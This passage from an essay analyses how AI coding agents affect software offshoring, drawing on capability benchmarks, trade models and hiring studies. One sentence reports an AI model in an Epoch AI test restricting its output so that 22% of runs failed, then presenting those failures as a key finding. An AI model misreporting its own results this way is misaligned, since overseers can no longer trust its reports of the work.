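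Outsourcing firms also have handicaps. Checking the code takes experienced people, and the usual staffing pyramid has few of them. According to Forrester, much of the knowledge that good software needs, such as business rules, exceptions and how much risk is acceptable, sits inside the client's organisation. The client would have to collect it and hand it over, and knowledge transfer caused much of the extra cost of offshoring. A firm that checks its own code also has a reason to be lenient, unless failures would cost it a lot under its guarantee. And spreading risk works only if failures are mostly independent. A firm that builds hundreds of systems with the same AI model could find the same security hole in all of them at once.

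Even a profitable assurance business would employ fewer people on each job. If the stock-control system once took 150 hours of coding and checking and now takes only the 60 hours of checking, a supplier needs two and a half times as many such jobs to keep the same staff busy. The graduates who used to write the code could not simply switch to checking it. Large suppliers could therefore do reasonably well from a flood of mediocre software while hiring far fewer beginners.

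## If AI matches or surpasses human developers

In the third scenario, an AI agent can complete a software job from the client's description at least as well as a human developer. Human review no longer slows the work, and low wages abroad lose most of their appeal. Two measures of progress toward this seem to conflict. In METR's tests, the best models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best published score is about one project in six.

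### What AI can do alone

METR estimates an AI agent's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long after a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

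The 27 hours measure how hard the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish several times faster. Agents' success also varies a lot among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A client therefore can't count on getting a job done by rerunning the agent.

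The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, though, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months.

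Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so models advanced through that range easily. This doesn't explain the growth in time horizons since August 2025, when GPT-5 had already passed that range.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work. It has 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at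 least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the best score is probably higher now.

### Why the two measures disagree

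METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The index covers software along with jewellery design, floor plans, animation and audio, for which an agent has to operate graphical programs.

METR and the index also use different standards. A program can score METR's tasks, whereas people judge the index projects as a client would. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. In one index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. That supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about using AI to check AI.

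Project length also doesn't predict whether AI will succeed on the index, since the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time people need increases. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which may be quick work for a professional, but they finish some jobs in minutes that take people hours. The index therefore can't produce a time horizon.

METR's tasks are closer to outsourced software work, but the index's standard is closer to the client's. Evidence from companies' own work suggests that the standard matters a good deal. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, using data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating METR's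 chart would have given roughly 5 and 11 hours, respectively.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models met 65% of the standards for a human employee, and Epoch AI would have had to reject or revise every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited its subjects' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding. About a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models still fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch AI had already dropped basic charts from its tests, because Fable 5.1 usually made them acceptably on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step.

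These results make sense together if AI does best on fully specified tasks whose answers a program can check. METR says its human times are closest to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. They therefore represent a supplier's new graduate better than someone who has maintained a bank's payment system for ten years. So AI already matches human developers on much of the work in a migration and is furthest from matching them on new applications. As a rough guess, there is a two in five chance that by the end of 2028 an agent will usually be able to deliver, without a human developer, a typical custom business application that the client accepts.

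Even an agent with a low success rate can be useful if a failed attempt is cheap. Suppose a client tries the agent first and pays a freelancer $200 if the result is unusable. Fable 5 succeeds about 16% of the time, so trying it first avoids an average of $32 in freelancer fees. The client saves money overall only if running the agent and inspecting its work cost less than that. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though the average cost may have been much lower. At an 80% success rate, the client could spend up to $160 per attempt before losing money.

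### Why better AI could mean more offshoring

Ide and Talamas (2025) show in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* that offshoring need not shrink steadily as AI improves. In their model, AI with the knowledge of a routine worker reduces offshoring, while AI with the knowledge of an expert increases it.

The model divides knowledge work between workers, who try problems, and solvers, who help when the workers get stuck. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of the problems and passes on the rest. Each request takes up c hours of a solver's time. If each worker tries one problem an hour, n workers send n × (1 − z) requests, and a solver is fully busy when those requests take up the whole hour. One solver can therefore support

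n = 1 ÷ (c × (1 − z))

workers. If z = 0.5 and c = 0.1, that is 20 workers. If z = 0.8, it is 50, because better workers ask for help less often. Before AI, the rich country specialises in solving and the poorer one in routine work, which is roughly how a client's architects and an offshore team of juniors divide a project.

AI turns computing power into agents with a fixed level of knowledge, and firms use each agent where it adds the most value. Suppose that offshore workers can solve half of the problems they face (z = 0.5), and that 20 of them solve 10 problems an hour without help. An agent with z = 0.8 could advise those 20 workers and raise the total by 6, to 16, but it would solve only 0.8 problems an hour if it did routine work itself. An agent with z = 0.5 gets stuck on the same problems as the workers, so it can't help them as an adviser, and firms use it for routine work.

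Now suppose 10 human solvers in the rich country support 200 offshore workers, and firms get enough computing power for 20 agents.

| | Basic AI (z = 0.5) | Sophisticated AI (z = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems an agent solves per hour on its own | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Extra problems solved if it advises 20 workers | 0 | 6 |
| Best use | Routine work | Advising |
| Offshore workers that rich-country solvers and AI can support | 180 | 600 |

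Basic agents take up the time of one human solver, who used to support 20 offshore workers. Those workers have to find other help, and the most knowledgeable of them may become solvers themselves. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains that if enough of them do, the poorer country could start exporting problem-solving. By contrast, sophisticated agents add 20 solvers, who can support another 400 workers, so firms compete to hire more people abroad for routine work.

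The paper is theoretical, and its published replication code (2025) uses only simulations, so the figures can show which way trade might move but not by how much. Whether the result applies to software outsourcing depends on the assumptions.

The result for sophisticated AI needs computing power to be scarce. An offshore worker with an AI adviser solves the same 80% of problems as an agent with z = 0.8 working alone. Suppose the worker costs $10 an hour and an hour of agent time costs p dollars, where an agent-hour is the computing power needed to try as many problems as a person tries in an hour. The worker passes on half the problems, and each request takes a tenth of an agent-hour, so the advice costs 0.05 × p. The person is worth hiring only if

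10 + 0.05 × p < p

which means p has to be above about $10.50. If agent time is cheaper, firms with a limited amount of work will give all of it to the agents. Claude Code's average bill of about $13 per active day is already below that line if it buys more than an hour and a quarter of a developer's work. Fable 5's budget on the index, up to $150 for a project with a median length of 11.5 hours, is at most about $13 an hour. Sophisticated AI can therefore increase offshoring only while there is too little computing power for agents to do the routine work as well.

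Ide and Talamàs also assume that all the computing power is in the rich country. An offshore supplier can rent an agent over the internet, as Infosys does with GitHub Copilot, so the location of the data centre hardly affects who can use it, but it does affect who earns the income and who can regulate it. In the model, if only the poorer country banned autonomous AI, its less skilled workers would gain little and its most knowledgeable people would lose. A worldwide restriction would help less skilled workers, but Ide and Talamàs (2025) note in slides for *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that it would also reduce output. India could not protect its junior programmers by banning coding agents, because American clients could still use them in the United States.

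The model's most doubtful assumption is that everyone has a job. Workers displaced by basic AI move straight to another role. Real software firms can't immediately turn a 23-year-old graduate into a solver, because people become solvers partly by doing the routine work that the agents have taken over.

### Basic in one country, advanced in another

The companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), defines AI as basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before AI, and as advanced if it knows as much as people who were solvers. So whether an AI counts as basic or advanced depends on whom a firm compares it with.

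Suppose that workers in a rich country can solve 70% of problems (z = 0.7) and solvers 95%, while at a software firm that serves the home market in a poorer country, workers can solve 40% and solvers 60%. An AI agent with z = 0.7 can do routine work for the rich-country firm. At the poorer country's firm, it can give better advice than anyone on the staff, which raises the share of problems the firm can solve from 60% to 70%. The same AI can therefore reduce the poorer country's exports of routine work while improving the software that its hospitals and shops can buy.

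Whether AI counts as basic or sophisticated can also vary within one project. AI may have more knowledge of COBOL than almost any graduate in Bangalore, but less of a particular bank's exceptions than the person who has looked after them for twenty years. The theory ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, and real AI doesn't fit on it. Coding agents can solve technical problems that most senior developers can't, yet still misjudge what the client wanted. Most of the problems left for people in a software project are about what the client wants. Current agents therefore behave more like basic AI, with a human expert above them, even though their technical ability is sophisticated. If so, the theory predicts less offshoring of routine work for now.

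### Who keeps the saving

A cheap agent lowers a client's costs only if the AI supplier charges a low price. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country that buys AI agents from abroad. The price lies between what the agent costs to run and what the buyer would pay a person to do the same work:

price = s × human cost + (1 − s) × running cost

Here s is the share of the saving that the AI supplier can get by bargaining. If a person costs $30 and the agent costs $2 to run, equal bargaining (s = 0.5) gives a price of $16, so the buyer and the supplier each gain $14. If many suppliers offered equally good agents, s would be close to zero and the price close to $2.

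Whether the buying country gains depends on which firms use the agents. Levy Yeyati compares exporters with local services, such as an accounting firm whose customers are all at home. He focuses on what happens once wages have fallen to the lowest level at which people will still work, so that further displacement leaves them without paid hours. The table applies his formulas for Brazil to the $30 example and shows how a small increase in the use of agents, starting from none, changes value added. Value added is the value of what the country produces minus what it pays for the agents, at constant prices.

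| AI supplier's share of the saving | Price | Agents in exporting firms | Agents in local services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.40 | Value added rises | Value added rises |
| 50% | $16.00 | Value added rises | Value added falls |
| 80% | $24.40 | Value added falls | Value added falls |

When a local accounting firm replaces a $30 worker with a $16 agent, the $16 leaves the country and the worker earns nothing. Spending at home falls, so other local workers lose some hours. An exporter that makes the same switch can cut its prices and sell more abroad, and the extra sales bring in foreign currency to pay for the agents. So the agent's price has to be below about 15% of the human cost before adoption in local services raises value added, but only below about 66% for exporters. If the supplier's share is above these thresholds, further adoption lowers value added however little the agent costs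 to run. Using Mexico's accounts, the thresholds are about 17% and 45%. With full employment the problem goes away, because displaced workers produce something else.

These thresholds come from economic accounts for 2014, and Levy Yeyati doesn't observe what AI suppliers actually obtain in bargaining or study India. Still, an Indian outsourcing firm is an exporter, so it belongs to the more favourable case if cheaper work brings in enough new orders. Whether it would is uncertain, for the reasons given in the discussion of demand elasticity. Levy Yeyati also finds that a lower export price makes it harder to preserve national income, and clients are asking Indian firms for lower prices.

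He adds that agents can become harder to give up than to adopt. If a country stops doing some kind of work, its people lose the skill. Going back to them then costs more, so the AI supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed. If the price of the human alternative rises from $30 to $40, the agent's price rises from $16 to $21, assuming both sides have equal bargaining power. A rival AI supplier would limit the increase.

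The same reasoning applied to American clients suggests that offshore developers hold down the price of AI even when they don't get the work. Suppose developers cost $100 an hour at home and $35 offshore, ignoring the cost of distance. If the client and the AI supplier split the gain equally, an agent that costs $2 an hour to run would sell for $51 when the only alternative is the home developer, but for $18.50 when an offshore developer is also available. If the offshore industry shrank so much that clients could no longer use it, they might lose part of their saving, unless AI suppliers competed hard with one another.

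### Service exports as a route to growth

Some writers think the loss would reach far beyond the software industry. They argue that countries escape poverty by moving from farming to manufacturing to services, selling to richer countries at each stage. Exports bring in the foreign currency that growing economies need to import machinery, and exporting firms learn to work to higher standards. The blog Under Development describes an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen Egyptian rug workshops. Those workshops reported 16 to 26% higher profits and eventually made better rugs with the same looms and materials.

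Manufacturing already offers fewer jobs than it did. Bangladesh exported three times as much clothing in 2024 as in 2010, with about the same number of garment workers. Selling services over the internet looked like another way for poorer countries to develop, but work that is entirely digital and easy to check is easy to both offshore and automate. The guest commentary *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of Kenya, which wants a million jobs in business-process outsourcing within five years. If firms in rich countries run AI agents at home instead, Kenya may be too late to get those jobs.

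Workers in poor countries can use AI too, and companies may keep hiring them for as long as they are cheaper than agents. Under Development argues that this price advantage is unlikely to last, because the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability has been falling by 10 to 50 times a year, while wages stay level or, ideally, rise. At that rate, an agent that costs ten times as much as an offshore worker today would cost the same within a year. Companies' AI bills have risen because they use more AI and newer models, but once an older model is good enough for a routine job, companies can keep using it as its price falls. Even workers who keep their jobs would find it hard to earn more than the agent costs.

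Employment figures don't yet show a collapse. Under Development acknowledges that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employs 1.9 million people and brings in over 8% of GDP, grew again in 2025. But it added 80,000 jobs that year, down from 120,000 in 2024 and 135,000 in 2023. This slowdown could be the start of a decline or a return to normal after the unusual growth of the pandemic years.

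The argument is also stronger for some countries than others. India's technology industry employs about 6 million people in a country of more than 1.4 billion, so it was never going to provide mass employment as factories did in South Korea. India mainly stands to lose foreign earnings and well-paid jobs for graduates. Its large firms, experienced engineers and long relationships with clients could also help it sell AI-assisted work. A country that has not yet built an outsourcing industry lacks these advantages.

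AI this capable could also benefit poorer countries. Under Development expects cheaper services to help poor consumers, for example in a clinic with no doctor, though this doesn't replace export income. According to Ide and Talamàs, sophisticated AI would raise demand for routine workers abroad, but only while computing power is scarce. AI Frontiers suggests that poorer countries turn to healthcare, education and tourism, where AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them. Of these, only tourism already earns many countries a lot of foreign currency.

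### What work people might keep

If agents write better code than people, any remaining human work would have to depend on something other than programming skill. Three possibilities are accountability, access and local knowledge, and none of them clearly favours an offshore supplier.

Clients need someone to hold responsible when software fails, such as when a payroll system pays people the wrong amount. They can sue a supplier or end its contract, but they can't do either to an AI agent. Regulators also require human involvement in some decisions, although *Under Development* expects these rules to slow automation only while they last. Large offshore firms could take on this responsibility by offering guarantees. But this may support few offshore jobs, because one person can approve the work of many agents, and a regulator may want that person in its own country.

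Access means permission to enter a client's systems and see its data. A bank may let an Indian supplier's staff into its customer records under a long-standing contract but refuse to let in a new AI product. This protects existing suppliers from newcomers, but only until the bank trusts the AI product, which may happen quickly if it runs on the bank's own computers. Some access is physical, such as watching how a warehouse uses its scanners, and programmers in another country don't have that either.

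The German financial firm found local knowledge the hardest thing to pass on to its vendors. People who have maintained a client's systems for many years have this knowledge wherever they live, but new graduates don't. A captive centre may keep experienced people longer than a supplier that rotates its staff. Offshore programmers know their own countries better than any foreign client does, but that mainly helps them sell software at home.

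In the distance model, there must also be more than about 308 hours of this work to justify the cost of distance. A job that once took 1,000 hours of programming might need 30 hours of human decisions, which a client would rather buy locally. A supplier that looks after one client's systems for years can pass 308 hours by combining many small jobs, but a freelancer hired for a single job can't justify the cost of distance unless the job needs very little explaining.

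## What happened to freelance contracts and company hiring

In theory, AI can either take work away from offshore developers or bring them more of it. It is hard to measure which has happened, because the job market for programmers was getting worse before AI tools spread. Raymond and Dillon assembled hiring records from 5,414 large companies based in the Americas and Europe. Technical hiring at these companies began to fall in March 2022, when the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and companies could not buy GitHub Copilot until January 2023. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, but anyone comparing only those two years could mistake the whole fall for an effect of AI.

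To separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, researchers compare work that AI can do with work it can't, or companies that got AI early with similar ones that got it later. Interest rates affect both groups, so their effect mostly cancels out.

### Fewer contracts for freelancers in poorer countries

The evidence most relevant to offshoring comes from an online marketplace where freelancers in more than 100 countries sell their work. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), a set of slides for a January conference, analyses the marketplace's records for more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024. Clients and freelancers were in different countries in 91% of transactions. Most clients are in the United States, Australia and Britain, and many of the freelancers are in South Asia.

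Betai and Chen first scored each skill by asking GPT, OpenAI's language model, how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human input. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the answers. Out of ten, software engineering got 9.4, programming 9.3 and web development 9.0, while soldering got 2.9. They then counted the contracts in each skill every week and checked whether high-scoring skills lost more business after ChatGPT appeared. For freelancers in developing countries, they estimated that

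change in the logarithm of contracts = −0.608 × exposure

where exposure is the score divided by ten. A change of x in the logarithm is a percentage change of e^x − 1. Programming has an exposure 0.64 higher than soldering, so the change is −0.608 × 0.64 = −0.39, which means that programming contracts fell by 32% relative to soldering contracts.

Contracts for a skill with average exposure to AI fell 34% relative to a hypothetical skill that AI can't do at all, so the figure doesn't measure the marketplace's total loss. If clients spent some of their savings on less exposed work, the comparison would overstate the loss.

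Betai and Chen put the fall in the total value of contracts at 53% beside their main results but at 43% in their summary. The table shows recalculated values for all four of their main estimates.

| | Estimate | Estimate × 0.65 | Fall at exposure 0.65 | Fall at exposure 0.693 | Fall given beside the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −0.608 | −0.395 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Clients | −0.601 | −0.391 | 32% | 34% | 34% |
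| Freelancers | −0.612 | −0.398 | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| Value | −0.820 | −0.533 | 41% | 43% | 53% |

The 53% seems to be a change in logarithms that was never converted into a percentage. At the average exposure of 0.65 that Betai and Chen state, the value fell by 41%. An average of about 0.693 would produce their 43% and match the other three percentages, so they probably used a slightly different average for those calculations. Either way, the value fell by a little over 40%.

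Clients who stayed on the platform placed fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth more. Freelancers who kept working had 37% fewer jobs, worth 41% more each. That would leave their earnings about 11% lower, a change that Betai and Chen could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that clients automated routine tasks and kept paying people for complex ones. But their platform-wide estimates, a 34% fall in contracts and a 43% fall in total value, imply that the average contract in exposed skills shrank by about 14%. Newcomers may have taken many of the small jobs while established freelancers moved to larger ones, or the difference may be due to chance.

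Work also became more concentrated, with the top 1% of freelancers increasing their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Many others dropped old skills and learned new ones, but they tended to choose related skills that were also highly exposed to AI. They didn't systematically move into AI skills, although freelancers who learned those skills saw the biggest gains in earnings.

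Betai and Chen found no effect on freelancers in developed countries, but this finding is less certain than the one for developing countries because developed countries probably supply few of the platform's freelancers. Baldwin had predicted that AI would narrow the gap in quality between workers and so increase trade in services. On this platform, freelancers with poor ratings before ChatGPT did start getting better ones, but clients still bought less from developing countries. One possible reason is that AI alone became good enough for the cheapest jobs, as in the model of good-enough software. Another is that clients could no longer tell from AI-written applications which cheap freelancers had improved.

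The exposure scores are also questionable. COBOL scored only 2.8 out of 10, yet Infosys reports using AI to move three million lines of it to a modern design. Random errors in the scores would make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

### Do freelance programmers always lose?

Other studies of freelancing agree that demand for writing and translation fell, but they disagree about programming. Demirci and colleagues found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers who use AI, cites this result. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found that demand fell in the parts of the market most exposed to ChatGPT.

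*AI and Jobs* (2023) found that translators lost work while web developers gained it. Web developers in the United States gained two to three times as much as those elsewhere, depending on the measure. Translators lost about as much wherever they lived. The paper attributes the difference among web developers to Americans' easier access to ChatGPT and greater familiarity with it. Even where AI helped programmers in 2023, it helped those in high-wage America most, which is also the opposite of Baldwin's prediction.

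Timing may explain why web developers gained in *AI and Jobs* but lost work in Betai and Chen's data, where web development is one of the most exposed skills. *AI and Jobs* covers at most the first year after ChatGPT's release, when the tool could help with pieces of code but a client couldn't easily get a website from it. Betai and Chen's data cover two more model generations. Access to AI tools has also spread since 2023, so the American lead is probably smaller now.

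*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell most for short jobs in work that AI can replace, such as translation. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. These findings fit the concentration that Betai and Chen found and the distance model's prediction that clients will stop sending the smallest jobs abroad first. A good reputation does not always protect freelancers, however, as even highly rated artists lost work and income after AI image generators appeared.

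### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

In Raymond and Dillon's data, companies that adopted Copilot early were larger than other companies, employed more programmers and had been hiring faster before Copilot existed. Their hiring had also surged in 2021 and then fallen back. A simple comparison with non-adopters therefore makes AI appear either to destroy jobs or to create them, depending on whether one counts hiring or staff. After November 2022, companies that would eventually adopt Copilot did 10% less technical hiring than the others, relative to earlier years, but had 7% more technical staff.

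Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using the dates of companies' GitHub contract reviews, which were set by old contracts rather than by interest in AI. In a large company, the legal, security and purchasing departments have to approve new software. They already meet to review existing contracts, so a GitHub review gave a company an easy chance to buy Copilot.

The estimate takes three steps.

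1. A year after its review, a company was 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a company still waiting for its review.
2. Its technical hiring was 0.073 log points lower, or about 7%. A log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm, as in Betai and Chen's estimates.
3. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference must come from the companies that the review led to adopt. Dividing 0.073 by 0.215 gives 0.340 log points, a fall of 29%.

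The 29% therefore applies only to companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, not to those that would have bought it anyway or those that still hadn't bought it. It is unrelated to the 29% fall in total hiring.

| Staff | Effect of adopting Copilot on quarterly hiring | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
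| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

All four ranges include zero, so the percentages are rough. Raymond and Dillon have firmer evidence for the underlying pattern. They had an AI model read job descriptions and estimate how much of each job was coding, from 47% for software engineers to 5% for engineers who design hardware and other products. Junior hiring fell relative to experienced hiring by 0.227 log points more in coding-heavy roles than in other technical roles (standard error 0.061), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

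Departures did not rise noticeably after a review, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference that is also indistinguishable from zero. The average company had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month, so a 7 or 8% cut in hiring takes a long time to shrink the workforce. Companies also posted fewer technical vacancies but took no longer to fill them. Vacancies would probably have stayed open longer if companies had been struggling to find people with new AI skills.

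Something else about the reviews could have reduced hiring. For example, companies might review contracts when they set their budgets. But Raymond and Dillon found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring. They also found no drop in the hiring of accountants, which a general freeze would have reduced. Larger companies tended to have earlier reviews, but allowing for size made almost no difference. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so an independent study of another company's tool would be a useful check.

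Copilot explains 10% to 51% of the fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024. The lower estimate comes from applying the effect of a review to every company, and the higher one from assuming that all adopters cut hiring as sharply as those that bought Copilot because of the review. Interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic, changes in American tax rules and other uses of AI may account for the rest.

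Adopters also raised their standards for experienced software engineers. New hires at that level had about 1.3 more years of experience since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Adopters made about 13% fewer outside hires at this level but filled such jobs internally at much the same rate. Raymond and Dillon suggest that Copilot replaces juniors more easily because their work consists of separate tasks that somebody else can specify, delegate and check with little effort. Offshore suppliers sell a lot of this kind of work, which suggests they are more exposed than the companies' own offices.

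### Why the India comparison settles nothing

Raymond and Dillon's estimates, taken at face value, mean that companies cut technical hiring about twice as much in India as at home in the year after a review. The table gives the exact figures in log points, with the ranges converted to percentages.

The uncertainty is far larger than that difference.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
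| India | −0.060 | 0.189 | −35% to +36% |
| Home country | −0.029 | 0.054 | −13% to +8% |

The two estimates differ by 0.031, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 if their errors are unrelated. Hiring in India would have had to fall about a third further than hiring at home for the study to detect the difference reliably. Both estimates measure the effect of reaching a review. Estimating the effect of adopting Copilot would require dividing both by roughly 0.2, which would enlarge their standard errors by the same factor.

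The main problem is that the average company hired technical staff in India in only 27.5% of quarters, compared with 87% at home. A second measure points the other way. After a review, the chance of hiring any technical staff in India rose by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points at home, though neither change is statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with Khosla's forecast, with Baldwin's, and with AI having no effect on where companies hire.

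Even a precise estimate would leave out most outsourcing, because it would cover only a company's own staff in India. If an American bank stopped hiring in Bangalore because it had given the work to TCS, the study would record a fall in Indian hiring, even though Indian programmers would still be doing the work. Raymond and Dillon also left out TCS and Infosys, because they included only companies with headquarters in the Americas or Europe.

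### Companies that grew after adopting AI

Foreign offices give a better picture of hiring across countries. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred which companies had adopted generative AI from advertisements for jobs that involved using it. They compared those companies' foreign affiliates, which would include captive centres as well as sales offices, with similar affiliates of other companies.

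Affiliates of AI-adopting companies reduced the junior share of their staff by 1.9 percentage points, mainly by employing more senior people. Their total employment may have grown modestly. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that over five years, senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% and junior employment fell by 3%. Employment in computer and mathematical roles increased slightly, with a similar shift towards senior staff.

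Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found that junior losses were somewhat greater in richer and more digitised economies. If companies were mainly using AI to replace cheap juniors abroad, we would expect greater losses in poorer countries. But the study covers every kind of job, and companies in poorer countries may have been slower to use AI. The study also identifies AI adopters by their adverts for people to use AI, so these companies are by definition recruiting. Studying foreign affiliates should reduce this problem, though some of the growth may still come from the kind of company that adopts AI early.

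This bias is probably worse in the most optimistic study. WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), a notice from an American accountants' association, describes research on nearly 22,000 American companies. Those that spent more on AI increased their workforce by an average of 10% in the two years after introducing it, and the biggest spenders hired 12% more people at entry level. Many were fast-growing and backed by venture capital, so they might have expanded without AI. The result shows that companies can adopt AI and still hire juniors, but not that AI caused the hiring.

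Two studies found job losses at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 65 million American workers and identified adopters by their job advertisements for people to implement generative AI. Junior employment fell sharply at those companies compared with others. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, had more direct information, because the Danish statistical authorities ask companies whether they use AI and record every wage payment. Measured against each company's earlier trend, employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 was 11% lower by late 2025 than at non-adopters.

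All of the Danish loss came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These small adopters shrank relative to their previous trend by hiring less, especially in occupations exposed to AI, and wages did not change. Raymond and Dillon had speculated instead that small companies might expand faster than large ones when software gets cheaper. The Danish study covers all industries, so a small software company could still behave differently.

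Effects on whole economies are much harder to find. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Executives may not notice small changes, particularly when a junior post is never advertised.

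The effect on young workers is clearer. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll data and did not find widespread displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Some of this gap could have other causes, including the slump in technical hiring that began before ChatGPT. Still, the company studies also found that the losses fall mainly on people trying to get their first job.

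### Large contracts and coding agents

None of these studies measures the large contracts that provide most of the offshore industry's revenue. The Freelancer.com coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied had budgets of $30 to $250. Infosys's annual revenue per employee is about $61,000, equal to 244 jobs at the top of that range. A freelancer's client can also switch to an AI tool for the next job. A bank that has handed a payment system to TCS must wait until it can renegotiate the contract, and it risks much more if the AI makes a mistake. Freelance work would therefore shrink first even if AI eventually had the same effect on both kinds of work.

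The data also end early.

| Source | Work covered | Data end |
|---|---|---|
| Betai and Chen | Cross-border freelance contracts | December 2024 |
| Raymond and Dillon | Technical staff of large multinationals | June 2025 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Staff of American companies | 2025 |
| Bonin and colleagues | Staff of Danish companies | Late 2025 |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Staff of multinationals' foreign offices | March 2026 |

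The data in the two studies most relevant to offshore software end before most companies had coding agents. Anthropic brought Claude Code to its business customers in August 2025, and Cursor launched its enterprise version in October. The studies therefore mostly measure the effect of tools that suggested code to a developer.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted coding assistants or agents at different times. It uses data on 718 companies from an analytics platform that records coding activity, planned tasks and calendar meetings. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but only part of the gain showed up in finished software or employment. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

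The need for human code review may have protected some jobs so far, including offshore ones, especially those of people who can do the reviewing. If better agents need less review, results from this period understate later losses. Raymond and Dillon point out that employers could also have cut junior hiring too far because they expected more from AI than it delivered. Some of those jobs may come back.

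## What happened to the large outsourcing firms

The large outsourcing firms have published accounts up to September 2026, more than a year after Raymond and Dillon's hiring data ends, so their results cover the months when coding agents spread. As a group, the firms are growing slowly, still make good profits and employ slightly more people than in the spring, but their share prices have fallen sharply.

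### From fast growth to almost none

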